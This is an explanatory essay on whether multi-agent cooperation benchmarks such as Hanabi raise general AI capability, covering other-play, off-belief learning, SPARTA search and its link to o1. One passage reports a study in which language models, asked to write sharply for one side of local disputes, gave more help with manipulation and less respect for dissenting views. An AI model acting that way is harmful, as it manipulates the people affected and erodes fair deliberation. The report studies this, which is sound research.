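# Whether multi-agent cooperation benchmarks advance general AI agent capabilities

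## What the question asks and how a benchmark could raise general capability

A cooperation benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to measure how well AI agents reach outcomes that depend on more than one agent. The tasks include card games, simulated kitchens and, more recently, programming jobs that two agents must finish together. Many of the people who build these tests are motivated by safety. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave their field its name and proposed studying how AI could help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The worry is that good behaviour in each system separately may not be enough. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area, explains that even if two groups each have a system that serves them faithfully and chooses rationally,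 both groups may still end up worse off than they would have been under an available compromise.

A benchmark meant to make agents cooperate safely may also help people build more capable agents. Dafoe and colleagues write that cooperation requires understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and having institutions such as norms and rules. An agent that can predict what others will do and explain its own plans is more useful for many tasks, including some unwelcome ones, and they warn that progress on cooperative skill may also improve deception. Publishing a hard test of these skills gives developers a target to work toward. So it matters whether progress on the benchmark improves only cooperative skill or makes agents more capable in general, and how much of any general gain industry would have produced anyway.

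### Agents, partners and conventions

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and observes what follows. In reinforcement learning, the program begins by acting more or less at random. Each result has a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, which is harder because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which keep changing.

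A language-model agent is built around a model that has already learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. Software turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message, running a command or playing a card, and returns the results as more text. Such an agent can read the rules of a game it has never practised. Its cooperation score may therefore reflect any of the model's other abilities, whereas an agent trained from scratch on one game can use only what it learned from that game.

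A benchmark for several agents must also specify which agents play together. In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself; in cross-play, its partner comes from a separate training run. An agent can score perfectly in self-play and zero in cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that practises with its own copy soon settles on one of the 1-point levers, say the fourth, and earns the full point every time. If a second training run settles on the seventh, the two agents score zero when paired with each other.

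Nine of the levers are interchangeable, so two strangers who each pick one of them at random will match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. The lower-paying lever is the only one that a stranger could also single out, and two players who both see this collect 0.9. Hu and colleagues built this insight into a training method called other-play. Let J(π¹, π²) be the reward that two policies can expect together. Self-play looks for the pair that maximizes J. Other-play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, here a shuffle of the nine levers. A convention based on a lever's number earns very little after a shuffle. In their experiment, the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed entirely with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both conditions.

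Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a new partner without prior practice together. It remains an open problem. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from a coordination failure between two agents who must pick the same card, and tries to fix it by letting each agent see where the other directs its attention.

### Skill, inclination and the kind of game

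The lever game is a common-payoff game, meaning that the players receive one shared reward, so their interests coincide. Hanabi and Overcooked, two historically important benchmarks, are also common-payoff games. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gave 25 language models a version in which two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they could have had. Two-player chess leaves no room for cooperation, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues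 argue that such pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest.

Mixed motives bring in a second distinction, between what an agent can do with others and what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, names these cooperative capability and cooperative propensity. Affonso's results show that models with similar capability can differ widely in propensity. The 25 models all scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination games, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its rate than the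 model's size or reasoning ability. Across successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash models. The fall does not describe OpenAI's models as a whole, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, but swings of this size are hard to read as changes in skill.

Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, found a similar split within single models. They asked seven models to help with local political disputes, such as where to site a shelter. The two Claude models that took this part of the test got the maximum score when explicitly asked for a fair compromise. The researchers then asked all seven to write for one side, first openly and then with the sharpest framing and few caveats. The second request lowered the models' respect for dissenting concerns by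 1.67 points on a five-point scale and raised their help with manipulation by 1.17. The exact figures deserve little weight because the pilot had only ten scenarios and its main judge was itself a language model. The effect went in the same direction for all seven models, though it was very small for the weakest, which had shown little respect for dissent to begin with.

A model's score on a mixed-motive game can rise because developers changed its inclinations, which need not make it any better at mathematics or programming. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a common-payoff game gain no reward by holding back, so their scores come closer to measuring skill alone. Language models' scores are harder to interpret even in common-payoff games, because the models bring habits from earlier training and may not respond to a shared reward described in a prompt.

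### Side effects and transfer

A capability externality is a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. They imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both score better, but only C is also more capable than A in general. Only B clearly improves safety. The effect of C is mixed, because greater intelligence helps a system avoid accidents but also helps it, or its user, do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call on researchers to measure and report both safety and general capability, though they do not hold that capability is bad in itself.

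*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example of a safety technique that also improved performance. The technique trains a model on people's preferences among its answers, and because people prefer competent answers, the model becomes more competent.

Transfer is a narrower idea that experiments can test directly. It occurs when training on some tasks improves an agent's performance on tasks it was not trained on. It comes in degrees. An agent that learns one card game and then plays a similar one better shows some transfer, but general capability requires improvement on tasks that have little in common with the card game, such as debugging a program.

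### Four routes from a benchmark to general capability

Bucknall and colleagues mention two ways safety research can advance capability: safety and capability may be correlated, or others may use a safety advance for a different purpose. A benchmark adds two more, because agents can practise on it and researchers can adopt it as a public goal. These four routes, here called measurement, training, method and effort, each need a different kind of evidence.

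The measurement route works if a cooperation score mostly reflects general ability. The dependable way to raise the score is then to build a more able model, so people trying to raise it will end up doing that. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a check for safety benchmarks that works equally well for cooperation benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, put every test on the same scale, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, so one number per model captured most of what the twelve tests measured. They then computed the rank correlation between that number and each safety score. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and Ren and colleagues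 count anything under 40 per cent as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with the capability number.

A high correlation between a cooperation benchmark's scores and general ability across many models would support the measurement route. A low correlation would count against it, as would pairs of models with equal general ability and very different scores. But even a high correlation would describe only existing models. A training method aimed at cooperation alone might still raise the score without raising general ability, producing something like model B.

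A benchmark could raise general capability through training if practice on its tasks carries over to other work. The evidence should come from experiments in which researchers train a model on the cooperative tasks, test it on unrelated ones before and after, and compare it with a second model that received the same amount of training on something else. Carryover is supported if the first model improves more on the unrelated tests, but not if it improves only on the cooperative tasks or if the second model improves just as much, since any practice would then have had the same effect. The lever game gives some reason to doubt carryover for agents trained from scratch, because a policy that fails with a new partner in the same game is unlikely to be useful outside it. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests coding agents in pairs, includes a partial control because it also scores agents working alone.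 If training closes the gap between the paired and solo scores without changing the solo score, the gain is in cooperation, but if both scores rise together, the gain is probably in programming.

In the method route, someone invents an algorithm to do well on a cooperation benchmark, and others find that it works on problems unrelated to cooperation. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes this plausible, because it describes the goal as a general-purpose learning algorithm that designers who never meet could all adopt. Confirming the route would take a documented case in which a later general system adopted the technique from benchmark work and its builders showed that performance drops without it. A citation alone proves little. It would count against the route if the technique depended on something peculiar to its setting, as other-play depends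 on knowing a game's symmetries in advance. It would also count against the route if cooperation research had borrowed the technique from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues relate other-play to domain randomisation, an existing technique that varies irrelevant features of the training data, such as the camera angle in pictures, so that a system learns to ignore them. Dafoe and colleagues note that a method from poker, a game of pure conflict, later improved results in mixed-motive games.

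Effort is the most diffuse of the four routes. A good benchmark turns a vague aim into a measurable one, and Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that this can set off large research efforts. *CooperBench* encourages researchers "to train agents to achieve higher Coop scores". Signs of such an effort are that developers report the score when they release a model, companies build training tasks that resemble the benchmark, and prizes or grants bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. The route is weak if only a small academic circle uses the benchmark, or if models reach its ceiling before anyone has organised around it. Assessing this route also requires distinguishing new effort from effort that has moved from other work. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that in machine learning some 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared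 with 2 per cent in economics. A cooperative benchmark that drew its researchers from work on those games would change what they study without increasing their number. And if a company would have done the same work without the benchmark, the benchmark's counterfactual impact is small, however many people it attracts.

All four questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow. Informed people could expect cooperative skill to be separate from general skill, or to be mostly the same thing. In support of the first view, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents on each of eight language models and found almost no relation between a team's results and its model's general standing (a correlation of 0.16). OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. If that pattern is typical, developers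 can raise cooperation scores without making agents stronger in general, though eight models is a very small sample. On the second view, a better cooperator will usually be a better agent, because working with a partner requires an agent to follow instructions, keep track of what has happened, infer what the partner knows and plan ahead, all of which industry wants for its own reasons. Affonso attributes the near-uniform coordination scores of his 25 models to the logical content they all absorbed from text.

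## Hanabi and the agents trained to play it

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It scores a point for every card it places, so the maximum is 25.

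On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A played card stays on the table if it continues its colour's stack. Otherwise it is discarded and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Losing the third life ends the game, and under the published rules the score is then zero. Some researchers let the team keep its points instead, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

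Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose Ann points out Ben's only red card while the red stack is still empty. Ben is told only that the card is red, but Ann would have little reason to mention it unless it were the red 1, so he plays it. Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Ann tells Carla that one of Carla's cards is a 2. Carla will assume it is the white 2, which would be playable, but it is the red 2, and the red 1 has not been played yet. Ben, whose turn comes before Carla's, can see her card and knows she is about to misplay it. The only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his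 newest card, and that Ann expects him to play it before Carla's turn. He does, Carla plays the red 2, and the team has played two cards using one hint token.

Bard and colleagues chose Hanabi because game-playing AI had its best-known successes in chess, Go and poker, which are games of pure conflict. In a two-player game of this kind, an agent that finds any equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) is guaranteed a minimum result against every opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because a signal is useless to a teammate who interprets it differently. Bard and colleagues expected success at Hanabi to require theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others believe and intend, and hoped the resulting techniques would help machines work with people.

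"The Hanabi Challenge" sets two challenges. In self-play, the learning procedure controls every player. In ad hoc play, an agent joins unfamiliar partners after seeing ten games that those partners played among themselves. Existing methods did moderately well in self-play. An actor-critic agent, a standard kind of reinforcement learner, averaged 22.73 points with two players and 16.80 with five, after 20 billion turns of experience. A hand-written program that uses modular arithmetic to encode information in hints averaged 24.89 with five. In ad hoc play, learned agents that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves did far worse with one another, and some pairs scored almost nothing. For example, one agent used colour hints to mark the teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used them to indicate which card to play.

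### Learning to signal

The first learning method to do very well in self-play was the Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, which Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) presented in a paper of that name. It starts from the observation that an action is informative only to someone who knows what the player would have done in other circumstances. All players keep track of the same public belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards that uses only what everyone can see. At each turn a shared policy looks at this belief and picks a table with one action for every hand the acting player might be looking at. The player looks up the hand actually in view and acts. The others, who know the table, strike out every hand for which it prescribes something else. If f is the acting player's private information, T the table and u the action, the update is

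P(f | u) ∝ 1[T(f) = u] · P(f),

where the bracket equals 1 if the table gives that action and 0 otherwise. If the table prescribes a red hint only when the partner's newest card is playable, a red hint removes every hand in which it is not. Two-player Hanabi has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of opening hands, so BAD approximates the belief card by card and updates it from a sample of hands.

BAD averaged 24.17 points under the lenient rule, which let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, and 23.92 under the strict rule. It developed a convention much like the one in the example, in which a hint of red or yellow meant that the newest card was playable. The partner played that card next more than 80 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of the information passed through conventions of this kind. However, a less specialised learner scored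 only a quarter of a point lower under the lenient rule, with 23.92. This was a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier turns) that received only a careful count of the possible cards. Bard and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BAD, declined to call it an advance for games in general "rather than just being good at Hanabi", because it had otherwise been tested only on a small artificial game.

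BAD was also cumbersome. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) addressed the same difficulty with a much simpler method, SAD. A reinforcement learner has to try random actions to discover good ones, but a random hint carries no message, and a teammate who cannot tell random hints from deliberate ones learns to discount them all. During training, a SAD agent therefore chooses both its current best action and one that may be random at each turn. The game carries out the second, and the teammates see both. After training, the agent stops trying random actions, so the two choices are the same and teammates no longer need to be shown both.

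With five players, the best SAD agent averaged 23.01 points, against 21.80 for the strongest comparison agent without the device. With two players, the scores were 24.01 and 23.97, so the device made hardly any difference. Most of the strength came from the rest of the agent, a recurrent version of Q-learning (which estimates the future reward of each action) built from parts that other researchers had developed for single-agent tasks such as Atari games. When *Learned Belief Search* (2021) appeared, the highest self-play scores came from SPARTA, which adds search during play to a SAD agent.

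### Playing with strangers

High self-play scores turned out to be poor predictors of how well agents play with other partners. Hu and colleagues, whose other-play method was introduced with the lever game, trained twelve SAD agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

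Other-play applies directly to Hanabi, with colours in place of levers. The relabellings that leave the game unchanged are the 5! = 120 permutations of the colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Each agent trains with its own random recolouring of the cards, so a rule such as "red means play your newest card" stops working because the partner may see the same hint as blue.

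Adding other-play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the network to predict whether each card was playable, without other-play, raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07, while the self-play score stayed at 24.06.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points on the lenient scoring and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An agent can therefore score well in cross-play with near-copies of itself and still be very hard for people to play with.

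Other-play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same however the colours are swapped, and one of the trained agents used it. The symmetries that other-play relies on are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead train a sequence of policies, each of which learns to play with the one before it.

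Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed the source of the conventions instead. An off-belief agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if a fixed policy π₀ had done it, but plans on the assumption that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of a situation, given the agent's own history h, is

V(h) = E over states s drawn from B₀(h) of V₁(s),

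where B₀(h) is the belief about the hidden state if π₀ had produced the past, and V₁(s) is the expected score if everyone plays π₁ from there. Let π₀ act at random. A hint that a card is green then means that the card is green and nothing more, because a random player has no reasons.

A small game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores minus 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also withdraw for a small number of points. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but half of the training runs settle on one code and half on the opposite. Agents from different runs therefore score 10 about half the time and minus 10 the other half, averaging near zero. An off-belief agent gives the light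 no meaning, removes the barrier and scores 10 − 5 = 5 with every partner trained the same way.

Repeating the procedure, using each finished policy as the next π₀, reintroduces conventions one level at a time. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past actions were sensible level-1 actions and can draw conclusions from them. The scores below come from the off-belief experiments with two players under the strict rule. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a bot trained to imitate human games.

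| Method | Own copy | Separate run of the same method | Human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had different network designs from the rest, so their row is only roughly comparable. Even so, off-belief learning nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play, and the level-1 result shows that a team can score almost 21 points without conventions. A large gap remained when the agents played with the human-imitating bot. The bot may be partly responsible, since it scored only 17.46 with copies of itself in three-player games. The method also contributes to the gap, because an off-belief agent does not adapt to its partner during a game as people do.

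The guarantee that separate runs reach the same policy also holds only when players take turns. If two players move at the same time, as in the lever game, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so the method reduces to self-play unless the designer imposes an order on the moves.

### More players and more human partners

Most of these agents could play only with the number of players they had trained with, because the layout of the bit string describing the game depended on that number. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) replaced the bits with a written description of the state of the game and wrote the actions as short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2". Their agent, R3D2, uses a small pretrained language model to encode both. It scores each legal action by combining the action's encoding with that of the game state, so the number of actions can vary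 with the number of players.

One R3D2 agent learned the game at every size from two to five players, on the same training budget as agents that learned a single size, and played competitively at each. R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play, yet in two-player games it scored about as well with separately trained R3D2 agents as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues think the text explains this, because two situations that differ only in colour differ in just a few words. Written observations alone were not enough, since a version that paired them with a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play and transferred less well between game sizes.

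The agent does transfer what it learned, but only from one size of Hanabi to another, and "generalist" in the title refers only to this. Sudhakar and colleagues describe their techniques as domain-independent and expect them to suit other text-based tasks, but their experiments are all on Hanabi.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other weakness, play with people. By then self-play had little room to improve, since SPARTA had averaged 24.61. The challenge, AH2AC2, uses 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website for Hanabi enthusiasts. The researchers trained networks to copy the human moves, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the human style, producing bots that stand in for human partners. Entrants get only 3,079 of the games to learn from, must register their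 experiment in advance, and play 1,000 games with the bots through a server that keeps the bots private. In an optional second task, the agent predicts human moves.

Dizdarević and colleagues tried several existing approaches, including off-belief learning and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods still have significant difficulty with human-like partners. However, all the games in the data follow one community's written conventions, so a high score would show that an agent can cooperate with practised players from that community, but not that it could play with the members of a board game club.

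### Whether the methods travelled

The method route depends on whether any of these algorithms later made a general system more capable. Their origins already weaken the case, because Hanabi researchers borrowed much of their approach from other research. Foerster and colleagues took the public belief from earlier work on decentralised control, and note that the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus also reasoned over belief states. SAD and off-belief learning both use Q-learning methods from single-agent research. Off-belief learning also draws on models of limited reasoning from behavioural game theory, and R3D2 starts from a language model that others had trained.

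Later work that builds on the algorithms often uses Hanabi again. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* builds the colour symmetries into the network and uses Hanabi as its main test. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play to a wider class of symmetries, which it learns, and also includes Hanabi experiments. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) takes its Hanabi policy and belief networks unchanged from earlier work. These papers document reuse within a line of research, but not a gain in general capability. However, they are a small sample, and a company could use such a method in training without publishing the fact.

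The algorithms also require features that most practical tasks lack. Other-play relies on Hanabi's five colours being interchangeable, which has no obvious equivalent in debugging a program. BAD needs a belief that every player can compute from public information, and off-belief learning needs a simulator that can restart from imagined states. SAD requires less, but the problem it solves arises only when teammates must learn to read one another's actions while those actions are still partly random.

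The engineering may be the part of the work that transfers most easily to other problems. Hu and Foerster ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics chips. They estimated that a conventional setup would have needed at least a few hundred cores. Fast simulation helps reinforcement learning of any kind, but developing it does not depend on studying cooperation, and Hu and Foerster were building on earlier distributed systems.

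The one technique documented to have moved beyond card games is the penalty that keeps a learner close to human behaviour. Dizdarević and colleagues trace it to several earlier projects, only one of them on Hanabi, and report that Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) extended it to driving. That application is useful, but driving among other road users is itself a coordination problem.

Researchers now use language models as Hanabi players too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses both Hanabi and Tiny Hanabi, a toy version with a small table of payoffs. The original table has a single best strategy, so agents that haven't played together have no reason to choose differently. The researchers therefore changed the payoffs to create two equally good conventions and a safe fallback. This can test whether language-model agents coordinate without prior agreement, but not whether a Hanabi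 algorithm makes a model better at unrelated work.

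## Search during play: poker, Hanabi and reasoning models

None of the learning methods described so far has a documented place in a general AI system. Search during play is a stronger candidate. An agent that searches works out the likely results of its options when it has to choose, instead of immediately following a policy it learned beforehand. Noam Brown, one of the four researchers who brought this kind of search to Hanabi, later helped build OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model that reasons at length before it answers. In a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that the performance of language models increasingly depends on how much computation they use while answering. If work on Hanabi had brought about this change, that would be a very large capability externality.

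### How SPARTA chooses a move

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). SPARTA starts from a blueprint, a complete policy that all the players have agreed on. The blueprint can be a hand-written program or a trained network such as SAD, and SPARTA leaves it unchanged. In the simplest version, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint throughout.

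The searching player keeps a list of every hand it could be holding, with a probability for each. When a teammate acts, the player removes every hand for which the blueprint would have prescribed a different move, much as BAD does. Hanabi has at most about 10 million possible hands, so a computer can store them all.

On its own turn, the player tries each legal move in simulation. It draws a hand from the list, makes the move, and lets the blueprint play for everyone until the game ends. After many such simulations, called rollouts, the estimated value of move a is

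Q(a) = Σ B(h) · Q_b(h, a), summed over the possible hands h,

where B(h) is the probability of holding hand h, and Q_b(h, a) is the average final score if the player holds h, makes move a, and everyone follows the blueprint from then on.

The player departs from the blueprint only if another move's estimated final score is more than 0.05 points higher. For example, if the blueprint would discard a card for an estimated score of 23.40, the player still discards if playing the card is estimated at 23.43, but plays it if the estimate is 23.60. The program runs at least 100 rollouts for each move, then stops simulating moves that look clearly worse. Together with the threshold, this cuts the number of rollouts about tenfold.

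Lerer and colleagues proved that the expected score with search is at most 2TΔ|A|/√N below the blueprint's. Here T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of rollouts per decision. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves this bound.

### Search by one player or by all

The guarantee fails if two players search independently. Bob assumes Alice made the move the blueprint would choose, but her search may have led her to choose a different one, so he rules out the wrong hands. When Lerer and colleagues tried independent search, the players did poorly.

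Their solution is for the players to agree on both the blueprint and the search procedure, including the random numbers it uses. Bob can then rerun Alice's search. He cannot see his own cards, so he reruns it for every hand he might have and keeps the hands for which she would have made the move she made. Alice has to do similar work to account for what Bob believes. Facebook AI's announcement of the result (2019) gives the example of a red 5 that Bob thinks he may be holding. Alice can see that he is not, but she must still allow for his belief because it affects his next move.

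Rerunning a search for millions of possible hands takes too much computation, so the players set a limit on the number of hands in advance and use the blueprint when a search would exceed it. They can also put off the reruns until later hints have ruled out some of the hands. With a limit of 10,000 hands, a two-player team could search on 86 per cent of turns, compared with 50 per cent when only one player searches. Computation rose from about 2 core-hours per game to 90.

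The average scores for two players, with a limit of 2,000 possibilities when both search, were as follows.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, a hand-written program | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| The team's own Q-learning network | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

Most of the gain came from letting one player search, which was enough to lift SmartBot above every learned agent of the time. When both players searched with SAD as the blueprint, the share of perfect games rose from 56.1 to 75.5 per cent. One-player search also helped larger teams, raising SAD's average score with five players from 23.01 to 23.91.

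Facebook AI relied on the judgement of experienced players when it claimed that the bot exceeded elite human play. Such players guessed that the best humans get a perfect score in 60 to 70 per cent of two-player games when they aim for one, but Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable statistics exist.

SPARTA requires the searching player to know exactly how its partners will play, so the scores in the table are all for teams that share a blueprint and don't show how well the method would work with strangers. The player must also be able to list the hidden possibilities, and it looks only one move ahead. Looking two moves ahead, one for each player, would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies, according to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), which instead briefly retrains the policy during play. This method beat SPARTA by a little in ordinary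 Hanabi and by much more in a harder version with fewer hints.

### Brown's path from poker to o1

Brown became convinced of the value of search through poker, several years before SPARTA. In 2015, when he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, the university's poker program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. The program had trained for about two months but acted almost instantly in play, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult decisions. Brown therefore measured how much thinking time would help a program. In a lecture for the university seminar *Stanford CS25*, he said that making the model 100 times larger roughly halved the amount it could lose to a perfect opponent, while adding search cut that amount about sevenfold. He estimated that a program without search would have to be about 100,000 times larger to do as well as one with search.

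His next program used search and beat four professionals decisively in 2017. Pluribus, which won at six-player poker in 2019, looked only a few moves ahead instead of searching to the end of the game, and cost under $150 to train. SPARTA followed later that year, and Lerer and colleagues describe Pluribus as its closest relative. So the basic technique came to Hanabi from a competitive game. Hanabi added a new problem, because search changes what a player's moves mean to its teammates. SPARTA's main contribution was a way for teammates to keep track of that change.

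Brown then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies but can break any promise. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, he recalled that people had suggested Hanabi, among other games, when his group was looking for its next benchmark in 2019. He wanted the game hardest for AI, and the group chose Diplomacy.

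The resulting program, CICERO (2022), first predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planner called piKL then improves these predictions by looking for a policy π that maximizes

expected score − λ · KL(π, human model),

where the KL term measures how far π departs from a model of human play. With λ at zero the planner ignores human habits, and with a very large λ it simply copies them. CICERO takes its own move from the resulting plan and gives the plan to a language model, which writes messages to fit it. Filters then remove messages that make no sense or would damage CICERO's position. In 40 online games against 82 people, CICERO finished in the top 10 per cent and got more than double the average human score.

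SPARTA has a direct technical link to CICERO's planner. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added the same penalty to SPARTA and tested the combination on Hanabi. The combination predicted human moves at least as well as a network trained only to imitate people, and was much stronger in self-play. But Hanabi played a small part in the planner's development. The paper describes the experiment as an extension of its method to cooperative games and reports it in an appendix.

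CICERO's planning worked only for Diplomacy. In Imbue's early 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown said that poker and Go programs had also used game-specific methods, and that a general way to use more computation at run time could "unlock a lot of potential". He later joined OpenAI and worked on o1. After the model's release, he said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he had arrived with the idea that game-playing programs did much better when they could think for longer, whereas ChatGPT answered without really thinking.

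### How much credit Hanabi deserves

Brown gives Hanabi some credit. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that thinking before acting had made a huge difference in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. This is the best evidence that Hanabi influenced his thinking, but he was looking back after o1 had succeeded, and Hanabi was one of three examples.

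Brown often uses examples other than Hanabi. *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024), a lecture given at the University of Washington before o1 came out, drew on poker, Go and Diplomacy. The slides for *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) go from poker and Go to language models, and their text does not mention Hanabi. On No Priors, he called Diplomacy the first major AI breakthrough in a game that involves cooperation, which leaves out the Hanabi result.

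The largest reported effects also come from competitive games. Besides the poker measurement, Brown's *Stanford CS25* lecture covered AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose rating falls from about 5,200 to 3,000 without search during play. As a rule of thumb, doubling the model's size and training adds about 120 points, so making up 2,000 points would take about 17 doublings, again roughly a factor of 100,000. Lerer and colleagues compared Hanabi scores with and without search and showed that the benefit extends to cooperative games, but they did not estimate how much larger a network would have to be to close the gap. Facebook AI at the time presented Hanabi as a further case of a pattern already seen in backgammon, chess, Go and poker.

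The methods differ too. SPARTA adds a separate procedure to a fixed policy, and needs a simulator and an exact model of the other players. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought, or written reasoning that leads to an answer. Hunter Lightman, another member of the o1 team, told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when a model trained this way beat the team's specialised mathematics systems and its reasoning showed it noticing a mistake and going back. The model did not need a list of possible hidden states or a blueprint for its partners. OpenAI has disclosed few details of o1's training, so game search may have influenced it in a smaller way, but nothing OpenAI has disclosed resembles SPARTA.

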